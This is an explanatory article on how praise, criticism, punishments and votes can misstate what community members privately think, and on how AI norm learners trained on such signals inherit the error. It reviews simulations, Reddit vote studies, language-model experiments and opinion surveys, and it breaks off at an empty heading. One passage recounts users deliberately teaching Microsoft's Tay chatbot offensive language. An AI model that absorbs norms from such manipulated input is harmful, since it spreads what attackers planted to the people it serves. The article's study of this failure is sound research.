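# When observed sanctions misrepresent private norms in AI norm learning

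## What does it mean for sanctions to misrepresent private norms?

People learn a community's rules largely by watching what its members praise and condemn, and some AI systems do much the same. These systems, called norm learners, infer which behaviour a community accepts from data about that community. Much of the data consists of sanctions, which are acts that convey approval or disapproval of someone's behaviour, such as praise, criticism, votes and punishments. Sanctions are good evidence of what people think as long as people condemn what they really dislike. People often do, but they also keep quiet, say what they suppose others want to hear, and criticise colleagues for breaking rules that they themselves would like to see dropped. A norm learner that takes sanctions at face value may then learn a rule that most members privately reject.

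Take an invented office of 100 people. Seventy of them privately see nothing wrong with leaving at five, and the other thirty think it slack. When employees guess how many of their colleagues disapprove, the average guess is 65, more than twice the true number. Over one month people comment on early departures 40 times, and 36 of the comments are critical. Each critic comments three times and each defender once:

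| | Privately disapprove (30) | Privately see nothing wrong (70) |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise those who leave | 8 | 4 |
| Defend those who leave | 0 | 4 |
| Say nothing | 22 | 62 |

An observer with access only to the comments would count 36 critical ones out of 40 and conclude that 90% of the office disapproves of leaving at five. A more careful observer would count each speaker once and get 12 out of 16, or 75%. Both figures are far above the 30% who privately disapprove. Even without the four insincere critics' comments, 24 of the remaining 28 are critical, or 86%. Most of the distortion arises because people who disapprove are more likely to voice their view. About a quarter of them do, while only four of the seventy who don't mind ever defend a colleague.

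Three quantities differ in this office. Private attitudes are what people think of a behaviour when free of social pressure, and 30% disapprove. The perceived norm is what members believe others approve or disapprove of, and on average they believe 65% disapprove. The record of sanctions suggests that 90% disapprove. Together with visible compliance (few people leave before six), that record makes up the public norm, the standard the community appears to support. The public-private gap is the difference between the disapproval that sanctions suggest and the disapproval members privately feel, which here is 60 percentage points. Employees overestimate one another's disapproval by 35 points. A memo with the results of an anonymous poll could eliminate that 35-point error without changing the 60-point gap, if the same people kept commenting as before.

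The observer's mistake is understandable, since researchers may make it too. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) write that the prevailing theory of norms assumes people enforce norms to make others behave in ways the enforcers approve of. They add that if insincere enforcement looks genuine to group members, it may also look genuine to researchers, who will then underestimate how many unpopular norms there are.

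### Is it still a norm if most people don't want it?

On a plain working definition, yes. A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow and that they back with sanctions. The sociologist Christine Horne, whom Willer and colleagues quote, offers something close to this but also requires some degree of consensus about the rule. The office shows why that word needs care, since it has a consensus in public and a quite different one in private. Expectations do the work better. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, report broad agreement among scholars, following the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, that people support a norm on two conditions: they expect others to follow it, and they expect others to approve of those who do. Neither expectation requires anyone to like the rule. (Philosophers have rival definitions, some of them more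 demanding.)

The observer is right that someone will criticise a person who leaves at five, but would be mistaken to infer that most members think leaving at five is wrong. The sanctions are good evidence of the public norm but bad evidence of private norms, the standards members would support if each followed his or her private attitude.

Ross and Wang think people rarely, if ever, hold a wholly private attitude. They treat it as a modelling idealisation, and say that what we call private is usually what a person tells intimates or a like-minded group and keeps from everyone else. That is private enough for the office example, since the seventy would say at home, or in a secret ballot, that they don't mind. The objection is more serious where people have never considered the question. Ross and Wang suspect that many heavy drinkers at American colleges have no view on whether students ought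 to drink like that. In such a case, there may be no definite attitude for a poll to measure.

### Four different failures

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group misjudge what the others privately think. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, stresses that the group is confidently mistaken about itself, not merely unsure, and that only a group can be in this state. In the office example, the average guess is that 65 people disapprove, when only 30 do. Pluralistic ignorance can occur alongside the false consensus effect, people's tendency to think their own view is more common than it is. Suppose the thirty who disapprove guess 72 on average and the seventy who don't mind guess 62. Each side's guess leans towards its own opinion, but the average across the office is still 35 too high.

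Sanctions can misrepresent private norms even when nobody is afraid or insincere. Imagine that eight people who really dislike early leaving run an office's morning meeting and often say so there. The others talk about work, and they stay until six because of the train timetable. A newcomer hears eight opinions, sees full desks at half past five, and concludes that most of the office disapproves of leaving early. Nearly everyone else concludes the same.

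Preference falsification means publicly expressing a preference one does not hold, because of social pressure. It can happen without pluralistic ignorance. Suppose the results of the anonymous poll are circulated, so all 100 people know that seventy don't mind colleagues leaving at five. The head of department does mind, decides on promotions, and asks people in meetings what they think of it. They answer that it shows a lack of commitment. Everyone present knows the answers are meant to please the boss, and no one has misjudged anyone's views or told off a colleague.

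The same can hold with no boss in the picture. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, point out that if a whole population is enforcing a norm, enforcement can be a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no one gains by changing course alone. Everyone may wish the norm gone. But whoever stops first becomes the lone deviant among enforcers, and knowing what the others privately want does nothing to change that. (They also caution that the existence of such an equilibrium does not show that a real group is likely to reach it.)

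Self-censorship is withholding one's view for fear of how others will react. Suppose the poll is the same, but the boss is replaced by two sharp-tongued colleagues who make a scene whenever anybody defends leaving early. The seventy know they are the majority but still say nothing, because being in the majority doesn't spare them the scene. They haven't misstated their views, though others may mistake their silence for agreement. Their silence leaves true opinions out of the record, whereas falsifying their opinions would add false ones. Loury (1994) attributes self-censorship to a community's need to check whether its members' beliefs fit its purposes. What people say in public is often the easiest evidence to get, and a heretical remark may be the best evidence that someone is a heretic, so members learn to avoid such remarks. Some of the 62 quiet people in the table may instead be busy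 or uninterested in the subject.

False enforcement is sanctioning others for breaking a norm that one privately rejects. Centola and colleagues contrast it with true enforcement, where people press others towards what they themselves believe, whether for the norm or against it. The four insincere critics in the table are false enforcers, and they are also falsifying their preferences, since their criticism conveys a disapproval they don't feel. The two usually occur together, and experimenters have produced the combination in the laboratory. But a team leader whose job requires him to log early departures can punish people for breaking a rule he rejects without falsifying his preferences, if he tells everyone he thinks the rule is daft. His colleagues will know his opinion, but an observer who sees only the log might well conclude that he supports the rule.

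Writers on the subject do not always distinguish pluralistic ignorance from preference falsification. Ross and Wang criticize a well-known 2016 review for defining pluralistic ignorance as complying with a norm while privately rejecting it, which is closer to preference falsification. In their own account, falsification sometimes supports pluralistic ignorance and sometimes does not. Willer and colleagues describe a norm that rests on pluralistic ignorance as a house of cards, ready to fall once the truth comes out. Ross and Wang expect such norms to fade slowly, and treat sudden collapse as the mark of preference falsification. Much of this apparent conflict is verbal, because Willer and colleagues count people who suppress their dissent under pluralistic ignorance, while Ross and Wang would classify many of the same people under falsification.

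### Factions, change and misreading

Disagreement between factions can look from outside like a gap between public and private views. Suppose the sales staff openly and sincerely condemn leaving early, while the engineers defend it just as openly and sincerely. The average of their comments matches neither department's view, yet a secret ballot in either department would match what its members say openly. Katz and Allport (1931), in *Students' Attitudes*, read two-peaked distributions of opinion as possible evidence of opposing factions, and a norm learner could look for the same shape. A learner that reads only the sales channel will misjudge the office's norms because its sample leaves out the engineers. In real factions, though, public and private views seldom match this closely. Partisans hide their doubts from their own side as well as from the other, and Miller notes that studies of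 factions that overestimate how far apart they are routinely find pluralistic ignorance within each faction.

After a norm changes, the record still contains sanctions from before the change. Suppose 80 people disapproved of a behavior five years ago and said so, and 30 disapprove now. The old messages are honest evidence of the old opinion, and an observer who checks their dates will not be misled. Sanctions misrepresent private norms when people change their minds but keep behaving as before. Miller reviews evidence that many White Americans who no longer privately supported segregation believed that most of their White peers still did, and went along with it. Sanctions and private attitudes often diverge in this way, so checking the age of the data is not enough. One also has to check whether current sanctions match current attitudes.

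Sometimes the learner has misread the context. "Off already?" may be a joke between friends. A harsher remark may concern someone who left at five on the day of a product launch with the work half done. Colleagues understand this easily, but a system that has only the words and the time of day may infer a rule against leaving at five. The critic was sincere and no one concealed anything. A confidential poll would show that the inferred rule was wrong, but the system needs more context to correct the mistake.

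### From Allport to Kuran

In *Social Psychology* (1924), Floyd Allport described an "impression of universality", the sense that everyone in a community shares an attitude. He and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in their 1931 survey of Syracuse University students. They found that fraternity members who excluded unwelcome kinds of student often attributed this to public opinion and the fraternity's reputation rather than to their own feelings. Miller describes the study as showing a tolerant majority that wrongly believed itself a minority, but Katz and Allport were less sure. They suspected that students might be rationalising their own prejudice by attributing it to the group, and they called their interpretations "somewhat hypothetical". The same problem could affect any study in this field, since people who hold an attitude may claim that only others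 hold it.

By 1940, Allport's *Polls and the Science of Public Opinion* had discussed opinion polls as a corrective to pluralistic ignorance. Psychologists then largely forgot the concept. Miller counts 13 entries for the term in psychology's main database over the five decades after it was coined.

In the 1965 West German election campaign, the two main parties stayed level in voting intentions while expectations about the winner swung sharply, according to AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence*, a university reference page. The German researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann attributed the difference to shifting perceptions of the climate of opinion, and in 1974 she set out her theory, the spiral of silence. People who sense that they are outnumbered go quiet, which makes the other side look larger than it is and silences more of them. A vocal minority can start the process, and Miller writes that the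 majority later begins to conform to what it takes to be the majority view. From then on, meeting more people no longer helps reveal what people privately think, because the people one meets are conforming too.

Timur Kuran, an economist, gave preference falsification its name in the 1980s and then a model. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, wanted to know why revolutions surprise nearly everyone, including people with every reason to watch closely. In September 1977, sixteen months before the fall of the Shah, a CIA study found Iran an island of stability. Kuran's answer was that Iranians had been hiding what they wanted. He places each person's private preference *x*, the position he or she would take in a secret ballot, on a line from 0 to 1. The public preference *y* is what the person conveys to others, and people choose it to maximise

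R(*y*) + N(1 − |*x* − *y*|).

R is the reputation a person gains from a public position, and it grows with the share of people who publicly take the same side. N is the satisfaction of integrity, and it shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. Kuran assumes that everyone publicly takes one side or the other.

In the office example, let 0 stand for "people should stay" and 1 for "leaving at five is fine", and take an employee whose private position is 0.8. Siding with the stayers gives her R(0) + N(0.2), and siding with the leavers gives her R(1) + N(0.8). She falsifies her preference whenever R(0) − R(1), the reputational advantage of disapproving, exceeds N(0.8) − N(0.2), the integrity she loses by doing so. This comparison depends on which side she expects her colleagues to take in public, not on what she believes they privately want. She may therefore know the exact result of the anonymous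 poll and still announce that leaving at five is slack.

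## How do AI systems learn norms from approval and condemnation?

A norm learner in that employee's office would have her remark as data, but not the poll. Its conclusion would depend on how its designers turned remarks, punishments and votes into an estimate of what the community accepts, and researchers have done this in very different ways. One team trained a classifier to predict punishment. Others infer rules from behaviour or take them directly from votes, and in 2026 several teams put language models into unfamiliar communities to see what they would learn. All of these methods are meant to learn the public norm. Some include private attitudes as tastes or costs that the designers set by hand, but none of the learners estimates what members privately think of a norm.

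### A classifier trained on punishments

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) presents a system called the Classifier Norm Model. Its agents are programs that learn by reinforcement, so they come to repeat whatever has earned them reward. They share a simulated world in which any agent can fire a beam at another within range. A hit freezes the target for 25 time steps and marks it. A second hit while it is marked removes it for 25 steps and deducts 10 points. Every agent can access the full list of shots, which Vinitsky and colleagues compare to gossip, or to a database that self-driving cars might share about what gets them honked at.

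Each time one agent has another in range, the list gains an entry with a context *c*, which is what the first agent could see just before it acted, and a label *z*, which is 1 if it fired and 0 if it did not. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing counts as approval, with no third label for being indifferent or preferring to do something else. In the office example, this rule would count the 22 silent disapprovers as approving of every early departure they watched without comment.

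Each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network Ψ that takes a context and returns the probability that the group would punish the agent in view. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over the M entries:

L = −(1/M) Σ [*z* log Ψ(*c*) + (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*))].

If the classifier predicts a 90% chance of punishment, its log loss is 0.11 when punishment follows and 2.3 when it doesn't. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and the classifier minimizes its average loss by predicting the actual frequency of punishment in each kind of situation.

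The prediction then influences behaviour by changing the agent's reward for firing. An agent that fires receives a bonus α if Ψ(*c*) is at least 0.5 and a penalty β if it is below 0.5, while an agent that doesn't fire receives neither. In the berry game described below, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, while eating a berry is worth 1 or 2 points.

A detail in the appendix changes what the 0.5 threshold means. Shots are much rarer than unused chances, so for each round of training Vinitsky and colleagues draw 32 shots and 1,024 unused chances and average the loss over each group separately. The two groups then carry equal weight. To see the effect, suppose that office workers see someone leave at five on 1,000 occasions in the month, and see someone leave at six on another 1,000:

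| | Criticised | Not criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves at five | 36 | 964 |
| Leaves at six | 4 | 996 |

If every entry has the same weight, the best output for leaving at five is 36 in 1,000, or about 4%, and an agent would be penalised for criticising anyone. If the two columns have the same weight, the output depends on each column's make-up. Leaving at five accounts for 90% of the criticised departures and 49% of the others, so the best output is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.49), or about 65%, and the agent would be rewarded for joining in the criticism. Neither figure estimates the share of people who privately disapprove, which is 30 in 100. The same remarks produce a permissive norm or a strict one depending on a choice about sampling, and the designers could not tell from the table which is closer to private opinion.

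Agents also have selfish reasons to fire. Freezing a rival for 25 steps leaves more berries for the shooter, but the shot is still added to the list as disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the earliest norm may be as simple as firing at any agent that might compete for a berry in view. The first examples of "disapproval" can therefore come from rivalry, and the bonus then rewards agents for repeating the pattern when they gain nothing else from it.

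### The groups that settled on blue

In the berry game, Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents share a field of red, green and blue berries and can replant any patch in the colour they choose. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. Eight agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other eight get 2 for green and 1 for any other. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so the others can see who has been planting and who has only been eating.

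Over 20 runs, groups with the Classifier Norm Model planted more uniformly than groups without it. Their most common colour covered more than half the field on average, and the agents earned more even after subtracting losses from punishment. They punished about as often as the comparison groups, so the gain must have come from a change in whom they punished. The model also raised earnings in ten runs of a second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, where apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution.

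Some of the berry groups settled on blue. Vinitsky and colleagues give no count, but they describe blue outcomes as clearly visible in their plots. They explain that agents act almost at random at the start. If the agents happen to plant a lot of blue and punish those who plant nothing, the classifiers learn that blue planters go unpunished. The bonus makes this pattern more consistent, so planting blue becomes the safe choice.

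How bad is a blue field? Under the game's growth rule, a field of one colour produces about three times as many berries as an even mix of three. Blue berries are worth at least half as much to each agent as any others, so with equal shares everyone does better under blue than with no agreement at all. But a switch from blue to red would double the takings of eight agents and leave the other eight no worse off, once the replanting was done. In that sense the group enforces a standard that nobody would choose over the alternatives. (The mostly blue fields also drifted a little late in training, which may be because no agent prefers blue.)

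These agents hold no beliefs about one another's tastes, so they cannot be mistaken about them, which distinguishes this case from pluralistic ignorance despite the close resemblance. The classifier predicts shots, and its predictions are largely correct in a settled blue group, where an agent that plants red is more likely to be hit. Publishing everyone's tastes would change nothing, because the agents cannot take in that information. The blue groups are closer to the equilibrium of universal enforcement that Centola and colleagues describe. An agent that prefers red but fires at another for planting it behaves like a false enforcer, but it does so because its designers give it 0.2 points for punishing with the group.

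In this simulation, the agents' private attitudes are their tastes, which influence what each agent plants and when it fires, but the classifier receives only contexts and shots. Vinitsky and colleagues deliberately keep rewards out of the shared data, partly because companies may be unable to disclose what their systems optimise and partly because people cannot publish their own rewards from moment to moment. Although the experiment had a different purpose, the researchers know every taste exactly, so they could test a norm learner against private attitudes in a way that no one can in a real office.

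The classifiers also stop learning at a fixed point in training. When Vinitsky and colleagues let them continue in the pollution game, earnings rose early and then fell. One explanation they offer is that punishment had eliminated the forbidden behaviour, so the classifiers received no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as forbidden. Freezing the classifiers prevents this, but they then cannot reflect later changes in what the group punishes, let alone in what its members want.

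### Inferring rules from behaviour

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, do without punishment altogether. Their learner starts with a list of 68 possible rules and watches what other agents do. Some of the rules are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory. Others are obligations, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps when it is more than 30% polluted. After each observation the learner updates its belief that a set of rules N is in force:

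P(N | *h*, *s*, *a*) ∝ π(*a* | *h*, *s*, N) · P(N).

Here *h* is the history so far, *s* is the current situation, and *a* is what the other agents have just done. P(N) on the right is the learner's belief in N before the observation, and π is the probability that agents would act as they did if they knew N was in force. Because 68 rules can combine in far too many ways to check, the learner updates its belief in each rule separately, as if that rule were the only one.

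A newcomer to an office might think there is a 10% chance of a rule against leaving at five. If people stay until six 90% of the time when the rule exists and 45% of the time when it doesn't, each colleague who stays doubles the odds that it exists. The odds start at 1:9 and reach about 114:1, a probability of 99%, after ten independent observations, even though nobody has mentioned the rule. An eleventh colleague who leaves at five lowers the probability only to 95%.

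That calculation assumes that the people being watched know the rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that this may be wrong, since those people might be uncertain and guessing too. They adopt the assumption so that the learner doesn't have to work out what every member believes about the norms. This greatly simplifies the learner's task, but it leaves out the mistaken beliefs about others that define pluralistic ignorance. In the office, people stay partly because they think 65 of their colleagues disapprove of leaving. A learner that treats them as fully informed will conclude from their staying that they know a shared rule, and it cannot consider that they may have misjudged one another.

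What people want has more influence here than in the Classifier Norm Model. To judge whether behaviour is evidence of a rule, the learner needs some idea of what people would do without it, and its model of the others includes the rewards they are after. An agent that walks past ripe apples is giving something up, which suggests a rule against taking them. In the same way, the more the seventy would like to go home, the stronger the evidence that something is keeping them at their desks. That is a sound inference about the public norm. Whether they think the rule is a good one is another question, and the model has a place for that too. Each agent maximises

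R′ = R − Σ P(N | *h*) Σ C(ν) ν(*h*),

where R is its ordinary reward, the first sum runs over possible sets of rules and the second over the rules in each set. ν(*h*) is 1 if the agent has broken rule ν, and C(ν) is the cost it attaches to breaking that rule. An agent that rejected a rule could have a low C for it. In the experiments, however, the agents all have strong built-in motives to comply, and the learner never tries to infer anyone else's C.

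A newcomer using this method picked up most of the five rules followed by three experienced agents within 300 steps of watching them, whereas learning by trial and error from punishment takes millions. By the end it had found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were real. Some of the false rules were near-duplicates of real ones, such as a rule with a slightly different pollution threshold. Others came from situations that never occurred. For example, the river was never more than 55% polluted, so the learner never saw anyone move about when it was and concluded that doing so was forbidden. The colleagues who stay until six because of the train timetable could mislead an observer in the same way.

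Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also ran groups of three learners with no established rules to copy. Each learner tried out rules it thought might exist, the others saw it comply, and the group became convinced of a shared set of rules, many of them useless. The researchers attribute this to the built-in penalty for breaking a rule. These groups are closer to pluralistic ignorance than the blue-berry groups because each agent is mistaken about the others. Its mistake is about what they know, not what they like, since it assumes that they know the rules when they are guessing too.

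### Reading norms from votes

Online communities produce large amounts of approval and disapproval. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) used votes from 13 Reddit communities on gender, politics, science and finance. It builds on the Return Potential Model, which Jackson introduced in 1966. The model plots a behaviour along a scale, such as very casual to very formal, against the expected approval at each point. The curve peaks at the behaviour the community likes best.

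To draw such a curve, ValueScope uses one model to measure how formal, sarcastic or supportive a comment is and another to predict its score (upvotes minus downvotes). Comments differ in many ways at once, so a language model rewrites each one to vary a single quality. In an example from Park and colleagues, rewriting "ty!" as "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score from 2 to 5, so ValueScope attributes 3 points of approval to the added formality. Given two real comments, the score predictor identified the higher-scoring one 73.9% of the time.

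A vote is probably a better guide to private opinion than a public reprimand. Reddit does not show members who cast which vote, so someone tired of the community's sarcasm can downvote it without having to defend that view. ValueScope may therefore capture private attitudes through votes, but mixed with everything else that influences voting, including loyalty and a comment's existing score. Members who never vote contribute nothing to ValueScope, whereas the Classifier Norm Model would count each of them as approving.

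The score also hides disagreement. A comment with 5 upvotes and no downvotes has the same score as one with 105 upvotes and 100 downvotes. Park and colleagues do estimate the consensus about each quality, and they found that norms with strong feelings and little consensus tended to change more afterwards. These two factors together explained between 9% and 28% of the variation in those changes. That is a useful warning sign for moderators, but the consensus estimate is based on predicted scores, not on asking voters what they thought. Park and colleagues validated their curves against the communities' written rules and earlier research, but agreement with a written rule is evidence about the public norm, not about private ones. They describe approval as only one dimension of a community's norms, and leave the influence of moderators to future work.

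In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI-written replies respect the norms of five Reddit communities for people recovering from opioid use. Following ValueScope, they treated scores as a sign of unwritten norms. Trained coders compared the highest- and lowest-scoring comments under each of 50 posts to work out why one had done better. The researchers added the communities' written rules and norms from 61 research articles, which would reveal norms that votes miss. But they did not ask members which norms they privately supported. The answers could differ from the norms the study identified, because people in a recovery group may hesitate to question the accepted advice.

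### Norms as patterns of sanctioning

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a behaviour as normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, or discourages its opposite, across a whole society of strangers. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of the weight of precedent. On this account, a learner that recovers the pattern of sanctions has found the norm itself. Similarly, a person whose memory of an action includes someone's disapproval becomes less likely to do the same, even if the disapproval was aimed at somebody else and the person heard about it through gossip.

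The definition does not include what the sanctioners privately think. Leibo and colleagues note that people condemn others for many reasons, such as to show which group they belong to, and that a social media pile-on can create an illusion of unanimity. They hold that a sanction has the same effect on those who learn from it whatever the motive. This is a plausible account of how norms spread, and it explains how a norm can survive without supporters. For example, if people criticise early leavers because others criticise them, the criticism can continue after everyone who minded has retired.

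The theory uses the gap between public behavior and private attitudes to explain why norms can change suddenly. Many people may be unhappy with a norm but say nothing because objecting seems too risky. If the risk falls, they may quickly abandon the norm, and each person who does makes it easier for the next. But the theory gives a learner no way to detect the gap before the change happens.

Leibo and colleagues want deployed AI systems to learn norms from approval and condemnation. They propose that each community or app should have its own version of a model, which keeps learning from the people who use it. They think a dislike button would be too crude, and want the system instead to recognise approval and disapproval in ordinary language, notice when someone breaks off a conversation, and learn from moderators' past decisions and from watching people sanction one another.

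Leibo and colleagues argue that a system taught by its own users would learn from a representative group. The office case casts doubt on this, because most people there never comment and most of those who do are critical. Leibo and colleagues give a reason to expect this pattern when they describe a well-taught system as a public good, which everyone enjoys but few will help maintain. Those few may well be the people who care most about the rule.

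In 2016 a group of users deliberately taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to produce offensive language. To prevent a repeat, Leibo and colleagues suggest checking whether a user is a trustworthy source on the norm and delaying new norms until those norms pass tests. The false enforcers in the office pose a different danger. They would easily pass the first check because they are reliable guides to what the office punishes, even though they are insincere.

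### Language models as newcomers

Recent experiments test whether language models can learn unfamiliar norms from the reactions of others. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a model in a small simulated community, such as a café or a clothing shop, that follows a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, such as which door to use or how to form a queue. The model has 200 steps to discover the rule while running its own errands. In later tests, even the strongest model, Claude Opus 5, completed its errands without a violation only 55.3% of the time.

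In NormGym, a red cross appears over an agent whenever its move breaks the rule. The other members follow scripts and have no opinion of the rule. They do not decide whether to object, so they cannot stay silent or object insincerely, and no gap can arise between public sanctions and private norms. Li and colleagues list public, immediate sanctions and scripted members among the simplifications of their design. The design is a reasonable test of whether a model can work out a rule from clean evidence, but success would not show much about how the model would do in a community whose members privately reject the rules they enforce.

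One of their findings is still relevant to real communities. The models learned most from being penalised themselves, less from seeing others penalised, and almost nothing from seeing others go unpunished. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrongly inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this rule without penalty, but dropped the rule only after it was penalised for a move of its own. A system like this in the office would learn mainly from the people who corrected it. The seventy people who don't mind would have little influence, even if they left at five every day.

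*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) uses exclusion as the sanction. A newcomer model joins a group of models that discuss exam questions, and the others reply "No response." unless its messages follow a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". The researchers also gave individual members harmless habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these habits along with the rule, and the better they followed the rule, the more they copied the habits. One newcomer listed four requirements as the norm, but the group enforced only one of them. The models did not become more selective even when the habits used up a limited word allowance. A norm learner with this weakness could adopt a rule that nobody supports, privately or publicly.

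One version of the newcomer in this experiment keeps a running estimate of what each member believes the norm to be. It comes closer to modelling other minds than the other systems described here, and it could naturally be extended to estimate whether each member likes the norm. At present it tracks only members' beliefs about the norm and the signals they give when enforcing it, and the simulated members have no likes or dislikes.

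*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) criticises studies that call it a norm when a group of language models converges on the same behaviour. It proposes also measuring what the agents expect others to do and to approve of. Those expectations are perceived norms in the sense used here, which the Classifier Norm Model lacks and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan assume away. A researcher who also recorded what each agent preferred when no other agent could see its answer could then check whether the group had misjudged its members' preferences.

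## How often do communities misjudge what their members think?

Researchers have looked for such errors among students, teachers, prison guards and whole nations. They nearly always ask people what they think and what they suppose others think, then compare the answers. In the office example, this method would reveal the employees' 35-point error about one another but not the 60-point public-private gap, because it doesn't involve counting comments. Most of the evidence is therefore about perceived norms and is only indirectly relevant to a system that learns from sanctions.

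### Drinking and segregation

The classic study is Prentice and Miller's *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), a set of surveys of Princeton undergraduates. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes three of the surveys, which it rebuilds to test how well language models imitate human subjects. Prentice and Miller asked 132 students to rate their own comfort with drinking on campus, and the average student's, on an 11-point scale. They asked another 242 students similar questions, adding one about friends, and varied whether students rated themselves or other people first. They also asked 94 students about a ban on beer kegs. In all three surveys, students thought they were less comfortable with drinking, or less in line with campus opinion, than other students were.

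Students as a group can't be less comfortable than the average student, so if their average self-rating is lower than their average rating of "the average student", they are wrong about one another or are misreporting themselves.

A much larger survey covered more than 75,000 students at 130 American colleges. According to *Students overestimate alcohol abuse*, a news report on the research, students overestimated how much their peers drank, in some cases by three or more drinks. This error is about behaviour, and a student could make it while still judging correctly what others think of heavy drinking. The result is therefore consistent with the Princeton finding but does not replicate it.

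The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman used national surveys from the late 1960s onwards to study white Americans' estimates of support for racial segregation. Only a minority favoured strict segregation, but white respondents overestimated how many others did, often by a factor of two or more. Both supporters and opponents of segregation made this error, so supporters thought more people agreed with them than really did, and opponents thought fewer did.

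In a modern parallel, Isenberg and Brauer (2024) found that Americans underestimate one another's support for diversity and inclusion. They suggest that news coverage contributes by reporting discrimination more often than support. The news site PsyPost reported that participants underestimated how many people agreed with statements in favour of diversity and overestimated how many agreed with statements against it, so they weren't simply giving low numbers to every question. But their guesses may have drifted towards the middle, as people's guesses tend to when they are unsure.

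### Climate action in 125 countries

The largest single study is the University of Bonn's *Global Climate Change Survey*. In 2021 and 2022, its interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people whether they would give 1% of their household income to fight global warming, and how many others in their country would. Worldwide, 69% said they would give, but the average guess was 43% (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026, *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*). People guessed too low in every country. According to the survey's researchers, a majority was willing to give in 114 of the 125 countries, yet in 110 of them most respondents thought the willing were a minority (Evans, 2024, *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*).

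The error varies a good deal by country. Powdthavee and Geiger put it at 12 points in Thailand, 13 in France and 44 in Guinea. The average is 28.7 points if every country counts equally and 26 if countries are weighted by population. They also found that people guessed that more of their compatriots were willing to give in countries where more people were. This could happen even if people don't know their compatriots' views well, because those who would give may assume that others would too, and a willing country has more of them.

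Powdthavee and Geiger then asked four language models to predict the average guess in each country. The best, Claude 3.5 Haiku, missed by about 5 points when it had facts about the country, including the share of people who said they would give. It was predicting the public impression with the private answers available. A norm learner has the reverse and probably harder task of inferring the private answers from public impressions.

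Americans also underestimated public support for specific climate policies in a study described by Our World in Data, a research publisher. They guessed that between 37% and 43% of the public supported policies that 66% to 80% actually supported.

The global survey is limited as evidence about norms because its 26-point error concerns willingness to pay, not approval. The question closest to a norm was whether people in one's country should try to fight global warming, and 86% said they should. Someone could know that nearly everyone holds that opinion and still doubt that they would pay to fight warming.

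### How common, how large and in which direction

Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers covering 434 beliefs and just over a million observations. The beliefs include colleagues' salaries, the number of immigrants, and whether other people in the village vaccinate their children. To allow for noise, they counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. Even so, a majority of respondents were correct for only 20% of the beliefs. For more than 30% of the beliefs, over three-quarters of respondents were wrong.

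The errors also tend to fall on one side of the truth. Bursztyn and Yang counted the people who overestimated and underestimated the truth, then divided the larger number by the smaller. The two groups were roughly balanced in only about 10% of cases. The ratio was above 1.5 in about 80% of cases and above 2.5 in almost half. In the United States, more than eleven people overestimate the share of immigrants for every one who underestimates it. Because these errors are lopsided, they don't cancel out in an average as random errors largely would.

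This ratio treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so it doesn't show whether people think their peers are stricter or more lenient than they are. Studies of particular communities can show this, and *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, by the Miller who surveyed Princeton, collects many. On race and gender, people have usually thought their peers more conservative than they were, because opinions had changed faster than perceptions of them. But at Vassar College around 1970, students thought their peers more liberal than they were. In another study, few schoolteachers favoured a harsh, distrustful approach to discipline, but most believed that most of their colleagues did. Prison guards each thought their fellow guards were less sympathetic to inmates than they themselves were, and inmates made the matching mistake about other inmates.

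In each of these cases, a minority was especially visible. At Vassar it was the most liberal students and staff, and in the prisons it was hardliners, who tended to see themselves as spokesmen for their side. Members think private opinion is closer to the visible minority's position than it is, and that position may be stricter or looser than what most members privately believe. The same minority probably produces much of the praise and criticism that a norm learner would record, so the learner may well err in the same direction as the members.

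The review's figures apply less to a community judging itself than they first appear to, for two reasons. First, many of the 434 beliefs are about outsiders, and people know their own group better. Democrats, for example, were 42% more likely than Republicans to estimate correctly how many Democrats are atheists or agnostics. The comparison between insiders and outsiders comes from only eight papers, though, mostly about American party politics. Second, Bursztyn and Yang included papers whether or not they found misperceptions, but they acknowledge that journals may prefer papers that do. Miller, citing work from 1985, writes that people in the aggregate are "very good" at estimating how common beliefs and actions are. Miller also writes that researchers have mostly found pluralistic ignorance by chance instead of predicting where it would occur.

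Researchers tend to study beliefs they suspect are mistaken, not a random sample of beliefs about group norms, so the 20% figure can't be read as the share of communities that understand themselves. A bias in the other direction is harder to see. Members who wrongly believe that everyone supports a norm sometimes come to support it sincerely, and Miller points out that such cases would disappear before anyone measured them. A later survey would find people judging one another correctly.

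### Are the private answers honest?

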